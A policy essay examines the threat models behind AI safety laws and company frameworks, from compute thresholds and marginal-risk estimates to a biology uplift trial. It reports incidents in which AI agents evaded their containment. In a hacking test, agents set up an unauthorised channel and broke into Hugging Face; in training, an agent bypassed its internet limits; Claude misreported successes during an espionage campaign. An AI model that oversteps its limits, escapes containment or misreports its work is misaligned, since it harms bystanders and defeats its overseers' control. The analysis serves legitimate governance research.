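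Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals. One takes selected scenarios and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A network can account for an attacker who passes one step being more likely to pass the next, which the multiplication in the poisoning example could not. Analysts can also revise its estimates when new test results arrive. But large networks are hard to compute, and somebody has to supply the probabilities, which experts often estimate badly. A company that signs the Code can therefore choose between very different methods, and a regulator would struggle to show that the company had chosen wrongly.

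### Why lawmakers count operations

All these rules apply only to some models, chosen mainly by how many arithmetic operations developers use to train them. The state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach. The EU's threshold is a tenth as large, and a model that reaches it is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The company may argue that its model doesn't, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold that does.

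A count of training operations is a proxy for ability, because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. It also has practical advantages. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions, to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, whether the rule is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A test of ability can't meet the first condition, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A count of operations meets the first two well and the third partly, because outsiders need the company's records or cloud bills to check the count.

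The right compute threshold depends on the threat. A 2023 order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because the drafters thought a small model with the right data could help someone design a pathogen. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, saying that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

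Better training methods weaken the proxy over time. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about 27 months. A company could then build a model as capable as the ones the state laws now cover while staying well below their limit.

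Lowering the figure would keep such models within the law but also bring in many ordinary ones. California's review could instead lead to a higher figure, because it aims to keep the definition on models "at the frontier" of development. If the largest training runs reached 10²⁸ operations, the department might recommend raising the figure, and the law would then stop covering a model that could still explain how to make a nerve agent. A frontier definition suits the fear of abilities that nobody has seen before. For a known danger, such as help with weapons, the figure would have to be set to cover any model with the ability, even after the ability became common. The legislature acknowledged the problem in its findings, writing that smaller companies' models may one day need a separate law.

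Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run. SB 53's count of training computing includes fine-tuning and other changes they make at this stage, but not the computing used to run the model. Suppose a model finds a way into a secure network once in 100 attempts, and the attempts are independent. It has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 95 per cent chance in 300, yet the training count is the same. By paying for more attempts, a well-funded attacker can therefore get a more dangerous system from a model that looked harmless in a test with fewer. This supports the earlier argument that the danger may lie in the whole system someone assembles.

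Counting operations is easiest to justify when the count is used only to determine which developers must check their models for danger. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold then has to do some tests and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error, because no one has a duty to examine it.

### The thresholds companies set

The companies' policies supply the detail that the state laws leave open. They take the basic form of if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified measure once a specified warning sign appears. The warning sign is usually a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

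The table compares versions in force in late 2025. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause on its own. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules.

| Policy | Main risk domains | Example of a threshold | Path it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that does AI research | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon | An attacker has the motive and some science but lacks practical know-how |
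| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Attackers are limited by a shortage of skilled people, and the model removes the limit |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | The same weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; models that undermine human control | The model can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe results | Someone uses persuasive conversations to steer many people, or a few important ones |

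The weapons thresholds are based on a premise like the first one about the home poisoner, that somebody could follow the path if they had the missing piece. The thresholds are also based on the assumption that the missing piece is knowledge. If attackers fail because they can't obtain materials or keep a culture alive, a model could cross a threshold without making an attack much more likely.

One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement is based on a different path. A model meets it by causing a "generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and keeping up that pace for several months. In this scenario, OpenAI's researchers set the model to work on its own successor, with no criminal involved and possibly before any public release. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, it now takes four, and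 a year brings 13 generations instead of two or three. Safety testing does not speed up to match, so a six-week test ends after the next model has arrived. Eventually a model acquires a dangerous ability, or aims that its developers did not intend, before anyone has checked for them.

Timing is a problem here because, at four weeks a generation, three months of sustained progress produces three new generations before OpenAI can be sure that the model has crossed the line. The company also lists an earlier sign, a research agent with superhuman ability, but that is harder to measure.

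OpenAI's policy also sets a much higher threshold for catastrophe than the state laws do. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but would fall below OpenAI's threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI set its threshold closer to those in the laws, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

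### Compared with what?

Many of these texts concern marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what people could already do without it. SB 53 does not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the general kind of AI model the law regulates. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the information, but not a competitor's model that provides it.

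Company policies are looser. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models when it decides on a release. Anthropic's policy said that if a rival had released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, though it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's policy has a similar clause. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own adds almost no risk beyond the other four, even though an attacker would have had no such help if all five had held back.

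The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the opposing argument that a company that keeps strict safeguards while its rivals drop theirs loses customers without making the public much safer. That is a reasonable objection to rules that bind only one company, but it is also a reason for a common rule. SB 53's baseline is closer to a common rule than the companies' own clauses are.

### How the policies scored

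In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which they later revised. They graded 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8; the median was 18. A policy that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54 per cent.

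Risk modelling makes up 40 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the total. The graders looked for published models covering every risk domain, a clear method, and validation by outsiders. Meta scored 41 per cent, followed by xAI with 31, Anthropic with 29, OpenAI with 18 and Google DeepMind with 13. Half the companies scored 13 or less. Meta gave a threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company. xAI set out five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon.

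Companies with more detailed threat models did not consistently score higher for governance. Meta scored only 15 per cent and xAI 16, while Anthropic scored 49. The Emirati company G42 scored 38 for governance but only 15 for risk modelling. A company can describe an attack carefully without giving anyone the authority to stop a release. Risk modelling also has a low weight in the ranking, so matching Meta's score on it would have raised OpenAI's total by only about two points.

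Nearly all the policies had three gaps in common. The first was the completeness problem. Nine companies scored zero for looking for kinds of risk not already on their lists, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. Some exclusions had a stated reason. Cohere left out nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it found the threat models and evidence for them too immature. That is a defensible reason to give a risk little weight, but a weak reason not to examine it at all.

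Second, no company said how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable, and none gave probabilities for its scenarios. Nor did any set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, the tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules. The companies had promised safeguards strong enough for the dangers that triggered them, but outsiders had no way to check. Third, the median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent, because most policies mentioned only research plans or nothing at all.

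The grades measure companies' written policies, so a careless company with a detailed policy would outscore a careful one with a vague policy. The study also discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy. But vagueness matters more once a law punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, because vague commitments are harder to break. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision removed a threshold that would be met if AI research ran at, for example, twice its 2020–2024 pace, and substituted a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The new wording is harder to violate, and the company gave no clear reason for the change.

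### Where the texts place the danger

| Where the harm begins | Assumed source | State laws | EU Code | Company policies of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After release | Outsiders who misuse the model | Summary of risk assessments, published by the time of release | Risk report to the EU's AI Office | Weapons and cyber thresholds; filters and monitoring |
| Use inside the company | The model | Risk summary to the state, normally every three months | Assessment throughout the model's life | Thresholds for automated AI research |
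| Theft of weights | Outsiders and staff | Published security practices; incident report only after an injury | Protection against outsiders and insiders; report within five days | Stronger security as ability rises, in varying detail |
| Training | The model, or a company moving too fast | Operations counted, but no limit on training | Assessment begins during development | Promises to halt, often with exceptions |
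| Company decisions | Managers | Ban on misleading statements; in California and Illinois, protection for staff who report dangers | Protection for staff who report dangers | Few independent checks |

The rules are most detailed about release, because that is when people outside the company first gain access and the company can still refuse them. They are weaker on training, although a model could deceive its developers or escape their control before anyone outside has used it. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois bill requires a company to assess a model before training starts, and companies send their assessments of internal use to a state office that has no power under these provisions to stop the work. OpenAI's policy went further by committing the company to halt development at the highest thresholds until safeguards were ready, though company leaders could accept the remaining risk.

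Under Hume's maxim, designers should assume that managers might behave as knaves. The state laws apply this to managers' statements by banning false ones, and California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. The laws do much less to limit how managers use a model that obeys them. For example, an executive who ordered a model to attack a rival's network and supervised it throughout would be committing a crime under other laws. But the risk would probably not count as catastrophic under SB 53, so the company's framework would not have to cover it.

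## How well have the threat models behind AI rules been tested?

The disasters that lawmakers and AI companies want to prevent have mostly never happened, so nobody can check these threat models against past cases. Researchers have tested parts of them in the laboratory and made numerical estimates for others. Since late 2025, real incidents have also provided tests, and several of those incidents began inside the AI companies.

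### Measuring what a model adds

Many of the rules turn on marginal risk, but few of them explain how to measure it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were concerned with models whose weights anyone can download, but the steps apply to any model:

1. Describe the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and against whom.
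2. Estimate the risk from the same people without the model.
3. Take account of the defences that already exist.
4. Find evidence of how much the model adds, given that risk and those defences.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

The home poisoner example shows why the middle steps matter. With no rule in place, twenty would-be poisoners produced 0.2 successful attacks a year. Suppose a chatbot raises the share who find a working recipe and somewhere to use it from a half to three-quarters. The total rises to 20 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the chatbot adds 0.1 attacks a year. If sellers already check their buyers, the total rises from 0.05 to 0.075, so the chatbot adds only 0.025. A test of the chatbot's chemistry knowledge would miss this difference, because that knowledge is the same in both cases.

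Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse and found most of the studies incomplete. Some showed that a model could supply dangerous information but did not check whether a search engine could supply it too. Kapoor and colleagues judged that automated searches for software flaws added little risk for the time being, partly because defenders could use the same tools, but that fake sexual images of real people added considerable risk.

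The second step gets harder every year. Jackson and colleagues point out that as criminals and everyone else use AI routinely in their work, records of attacks carried out without it will become scarce. Researchers may then be able to measure the baseline only by recruiting people and withholding AI from half of them.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, an American research organisation, ran an experiment of this kind in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Then 77 people, chosen at random, were given access to the internet and to the best language models from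 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked every chatbot they knew of.

The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

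The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so, and five of the 76 without. Almost nobody had expected this:

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
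| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much the models would help them. They also misjudged which tasks would be hard. They expected growing human cells to be difficult because people usually learn it by watching someone, but 55 per cent of the internet-only group managed it. Nearly everyone failed the later tasks.

The trial was a weak test because so few people succeeded. One more person finishing in the group with language models would have brought the two groups level. Given the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result is compatible with a success rate for the language-model group anywhere from a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate.

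After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, access to language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the registered measure, because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing some of the results have more freedom to find an effect. But the group with language models was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and its members who succeeded in growing cells did so about six days sooner.

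The models seem to have helped people start tasks more than finish them. They often gave wrong answers on the task that required exact genetic sequences, and novices couldn't tell. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

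Several of the companies' weapons thresholds are based on the assumption that would-be attackers lack only know-how, which a model could supply. In the trial, a good score on a written biology test did not lead to skill in the laboratory, which is evidence against the strong version of that assumption for novices and for the models of mid-2025.

The study is weaker evidence about biological misuse in general. The organisers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did the tasks separately without joining them into one project, so a real novice would probably do worse. Other limits may make the study understate the risk. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and so may gain more from a model than a student does. The most dangerous attackers are the few who get to the end, and only nine participants did, which is too few to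 study. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial's AI models also became outdated quickly. Most of the trial used models released by June 2025, and the newest became available in its last weeks. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. A repeat would take another summer and 150 volunteers, and its models would also be old by the end.

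The trial also could not measure how many people would try, because its participants were paid by the hour to take part. If language models made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and also led twice as many people to try, there would be 2.8 times as many successes.

### Putting numbers on a cyberattack

Researchers have tried to estimate all of these quantities together for computer crime, where there are at least some records. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine scenarios, from an amateur who diverts a company's payments to a state that steals secrets. For each one they estimate

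yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk from attackers with AI's help and the risk from attackers without it.

One scenario concerns ransomware against smaller firms. Criminals steal a company's data, lock the originals and demand payment. The team estimates that ten gangs of the relevant type each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4 per cent succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

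10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The figure of ten gangs comes from a chain of estimates. The team starts with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who use rented ransomware. It assumes that 200 are gangs of about ten people, that 80 of those target firms of this size, that 32 of those both steal and lock the data, and that about ten of those break in by the route in question. Each step rests on a survey, a news report or a guess, and the team's range for the number of gangs is one to 40. Its range for attempts is 75 to 500. The loss is about $4 million if both are at the bottom of their ranges and about $1 billion if both are at the top. Both extremes are unlikely, but the loss is much less certain than the single figure of $102 million suggests.

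Murray and colleagues checked the total against something outside the model. Their figures imply that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year before costs. If everyone in the trade brought in that much, ransom payments worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. One published count for 2024 was $813 million.

Multiplying the best guesses would usually understate the average loss. If the number of gangs is most likely ten but could be anywhere from one to 40, the high values pull the average up. The team therefore estimates such quantities as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, which here gives 13.5 gangs and a loss of $138 million. To account for the uncertainty in every quantity, a computer draws a value for each from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times with different experts. This gives a spread of possible losses instead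 of a single figure.

To add AI, the team needed to link what a model can do in a test to what criminals could do with it. It used two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and BountyBench, ranked by difficulty. It asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI system able to solve a given exercise and everything easier, and to estimate each quantity again. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These nine gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their reasons and answered again. One scenario required 50 such estimates from each person.

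That was too much work to repeat eight times, so for the remaining scenarios the team had a language model play five different experts. The team tested this method on the scenario that the human experts had assessed. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of the numbers of attackers, attempts and losses were sometimes 70 per cent lower, and when all the estimates were combined, the added risk could be more than ten times as high using the human experts' figures.

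The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, ransomware against large companies and spying by the most capable states. The simulated experts explained that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the drop occurred because the experts often gave narrower ranges than the ones they started from. For example, changing an estimate from "ten gangs, perhaps one to 40" to "ten gangs, perhaps eight to 12" cuts the average from 13.5 to ten, even though the best guess stays the same.

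The model also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions raise the estimates. It leaves out new kinds of attack, which lowers the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the figures for decisions, and offer them instead to help experts who disagree find the exact number they disagree about.

### Can anyone check the numbers?

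Touzet and colleagues argue for continuing with risk modelling, which they credit with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. The five industries they studied (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) all combine estimates of likelihood with firm guarantees against a few unacceptable events. A company that knows only that its model has passed a threshold can't tell how much a safeguard reduces the danger, or whether the reduction is enough. Touzet and colleagues concede that firm guarantees aren't possible for current AI systems, because developers train these systems instead of designing them part by part.

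Reactor engineers could estimate the chance of a major accident from how often parts such as valves and diesel generators failed. The comparison with AI is limited because no such failure counts exist for most steps in an AI catastrophe.

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported the open problems from a workshop of 22 experts. One is that analysts can model only a few of a very large number of scenarios, and nobody has a rule for when they have modelled enough. The risk totals are therefore best read as lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company choose between two defences, but a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough needs an upper bound. Analysts of cyberattacks share a standard list of the steps that attackers take, but nothing similar exists for weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

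Another problem is that the probabilities rely heavily on expert opinion, and the few people who understand both AI and a field such as virology are busy. The workshop's participants saw this reliance partly as a symptom of poor tests, with experts filling the gap between what a test measures and what a risk model needs. Using language models to simulate experts costs less, but it is circular, because a language model is then judging how dangerous language models are. A more capable model might even have reasons to slant its answers.

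Validation is the hardest problem, because insurers can compare a flood model with floods, but there are no AI catastrophes to compare a model with, and the model's purpose is to make sure that none occur. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of the model instead, which randomised trials can do. If an analyst had used the forecasters' 27 per cent in a model of biological misuse, the estimate for that step would have been about five times too high, and the Active Site trial would have exposed the error.

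They also suggest building several models on different assumptions. If two models give different estimates of the yearly damage but both show that one defence does more good than another, officials can act on the ranking. In a roughly similar way, the American reactor study of 1975 gave a useful warning about small leaks even though its estimate of the total risk was very uncertain.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

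In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

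Company policies had described this kind of threat, an outsider misusing a released model, more fully than any other, but their details fit this case less well. Anthropic's policy at the time had no formal threshold for cyberattacks and listed them only as a subject for further investigation. OpenAI's cyber threshold assumed attackers who lacked skilled people. A state-backed group probably had skilled people already, and the model let it do more with fewer of them.

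The campaign also tests the estimates of Murray and colleagues, who had run their simulations the month before. Their simulated experts predicted that current AI would slightly hinder top-level state spying. They did not expect the number of attempts per attacker to be the main source of added risk in any of the nine scenarios. Anthropic, however, described a group using AI to make more attempts, attacking many targets with little labour. One campaign can't refute an average, and the simulated experts were partly right about the hindrance. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not had, so the attackers had to check its results.

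Almost everything known about the episode comes from Anthropic, which sells the model and cites such incidents in arguing for safety rules. Security researchers complained that the company had published too little for others to verify its account. The episode is still good evidence that attackers will try to use AI this way, but it is weaker evidence of how much AI helps them.

### When the tests caused the harm

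On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed a break-in that had taken place between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that a large group of its own AI agents had probably carried it out, as it later described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents, AI systems that can take actions such as running programs in pursuit of a goal, were taking part in a test of their hacking ability.

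OpenAI had assumed that the test was sealed off from the outside world and that the agents were isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers.

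Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Three of its models, one of them used only inside the company, had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Staff had configured the tests wrongly. In one case, code from a model ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026).

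On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access during a training run and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

None of these accounts describes a criminal. The people who ran the tests wanted to measure danger, and the victims were bystanders. As far as METR could tell, the Hugging Face agents had no larger aim of their own and were working on the task they were given. They used means that their developers had neither intended nor prevented. The episodes therefore look partly like accidents and partly like attacks. The nearest comparison is a laboratory leak, although the agents, unlike microbes, sent one another messages.

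### Did the rules look in the wrong place?

Critics can now claim that AI rules focused mainly on the release of models and on misuse by outsiders. That is a fair description of the rules' emphasis, but some people did foresee other threats.

| Event | What the rules had foreseen | What they had missed or left vague |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Outsiders using a released model for cyberattacks | A skilled group using a model to save labour; a formal cyber threshold at Anthropic |
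| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Models that evade control; risks from use inside a company | A test as the place where harm begins; many agents acting together |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | The same | Ordinary mistakes in setting up a test |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | The EU Code's duty to assess risk throughout a model's life | Any specific duty in the state laws to contain a model during training |

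Loss of control and the risks of internal use already appeared in the EU Code, California's law and some company policies, but the commitments attached to them were limited. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, listed undermining safeguards as a research topic but set no threshold or predefined response for it.

The reporting rules also fit the incidents badly. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July. It makes loss of control of a model reportable if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack apparently caused neither. The law's separate duty to report a deceptive model might apply, but whether agents that set up an unauthorised channel have deceived anyone is a legal question. The EU Code is broader and makes serious cybersecurity breaches reportable even if nobody is hurt.

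If-then commitments rely on tests to reveal a danger before it causes harm. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at its top level, Critical, and in July 2026 OpenAI had not placed any model at that level. That month, the agents attacked Hugging Face during the kind of test that is supposed to show whether a model needs stronger containment. Almost four weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). This sequence exposes a deeper weakness in the framework's threat model, which treated testing as a way to learn about danger and did not list it as a source of danger.

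The incidents don't show that outside misuse matters less. Companies can investigate their own tests in detail, while a careful criminal leaves few traces, so the public record will overstate the share of incidents that begin inside companies. None of the incidents came close to the harms in the legal definitions, and, like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, they are more useful as warnings.

### OpenAI rewrites its framework

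OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended some riskier forms of training for several weeks. Halting such tests removes a danger, but it also cuts off information a company needs to know when its models have passed its thresholds.

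OpenAI's publications over the next few weeks still used the old framework's levels. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers and began releasing a restricted version on 3 September. This was the sequence expected under the old framework, in which the company reaches a threshold, adds safeguards and then releases the model. The agent that got round its internet limits did so less than three weeks later, in a training run.

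OpenAI responded by pausing other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Its report tied the decision to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), linked it to earlier episodes in which agents had probed American government websites. The company said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Although the framework had tied its strictest measures to models' capabilities, OpenAI stopped work in both August and September because of its agents' actions.

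## Do different AI threats call for opposite institutions?

Measures against one AI threat often neglect another, and some make another worse. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was a sensible response to agents that had got around their limits, but it did nothing to protect the company's models from theft, and it gave any rival that kept training time to catch up.

### Five threats and the institutions they favour

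If the main danger is that criminals or terrorists use a model to make a weapon or break into computers, whoever holds the model's weights can control their access to it. The remedy is to guard the weights, check who uses the model and keep its most dangerous abilities from the public. Guarding the weights is hard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a five-level security scale from RAND. In 2024 no AI company met the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee, but not a foreign intelligence service.

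Securing model weights does not stop a race. Each company or state fears that the others will not slow down if it does, so a promise made by one party alone rarely lasts. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten 2026) gives Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 as an example. Anthropic will now delay development only if it judges that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, and it cited competition as a reason for dropping its earlier promise. The remedy is a limit that all the leading parties accept together, with enough verification that none of them has to rely on the others' promises. *Against racing to AGI* recommends cooperation between states, as well as deterrence.

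If the danger is loss of control, it matters much less who the developer is, because even a careful company with good security could train a system that escapes its control. This threat is a reason for capping or halting AI development. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, want to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. In November 2026 the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubted that people could keep control of systems vastly smarter than themselves.

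A fourth threat comes from the people in charge of AI. Anyone who seizes a country today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems could remove this obstacle by doing their work. Leaders could build systems that obey only them, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI abilities to itself. The remedies are to give several independent bodies access to those abilities, make AI systems refuse unlawful orders even from insiders, audit them for hidden loyalties, and tell outsiders what the systems can do.

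Slow social harms, such as job losses, biased hiring and emotional dependence on chatbots, come mostly from how employers and businesses use AI. Labour inspectors, medical regulators and consumer agencies already have powers over many of these uses. Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, leaves such uses out of his study of AI development. He thinks they are difficult to deal with too, but governments have the tools, and often the laws, to do so.

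| Threat | Institution it favours | What the institution relies on | Threat it may worsen or neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Restricted access and secured weights | Trustworthy people holding the model | Concentration of power |
| Racing | Mutual limits with verification | Inspectors who can see enough | Theft of secrets that inspectors see |
| Loss of control | Caps or a halt on development | Every capable developer taking part | Racing, if some stay out |
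| Concentration of power | Dispersal, checks on insiders, transparency | Outsiders who can use and understand the model | Misuse |
| Slow social harm | Regulators for each sector | Time to notice the harm and correct it | Sudden disasters |

Sector regulation conflicts least with the other remedies, because a labour inspector's work does not depend on how many companies train advanced models. The other four differ on how many people should have the technology. Restricted access would limit it to a few people, dispersal would spread it to many, and a halt would keep everyone from having it.

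### One secured project

A government could try to address both theft and racing by merging its leading companies' work into one guarded project. In Belfield's version, the United States, its allies and the companies would form a partnership to carry out the largest training runs at secure sites. Rising costs may be another reason to merge the work. He expects that by 2030 the largest run could need a data centre using five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

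Suppose five companies each have a 5 per cent chance a year of losing their model weights to a thief. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its weights in a given year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Merging the companies into a single project would lower the risk of theft even if the project attracted more spies and its own risk rose to 15 per cent. But the merger would also remove the four rivals that could expose or resist a director who turned the systems against the government.

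Hadshar and Davidson raised this objection in an earlier Forethought paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They were uncertain how a merger would affect security and racing, but thought it would make a dangerous concentration of power more likely, so they judged it a bad idea on balance.

A merger might not end the race either. American companies would stop competing with one another, but China could see a national project as a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares such a project to the Manhattan Project and says it would typically lead to extreme escalation. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time, is a coauthor.

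Supporters of a merger can best reply that competing companies are a poor check on power. Shareholders appoint a company's managers and voters have no say, whereas democracies have long controlled armies that could overthrow them. Belfield argues that an allied project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. Several governments would watch one another, much as Madison wanted the branches of government to do.

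Civilian control depends partly on soldiers who can refuse an unlawful order, which weakens the comparison with armies. A merged project would need a substitute for that refusal, such as systems that no single official can instruct alone. Its members would have to agree on the substitute before merging, while they still had rival projects to fall back on.

### Open release

Publishing a model's weights has the opposite effect because it prevents anyone from keeping exclusive access to the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who devised the marginal risk test for open models, say one benefit of such models is that they distribute power over AI more widely. Wallsten adds that open models speed up research and lower barriers for developing countries.

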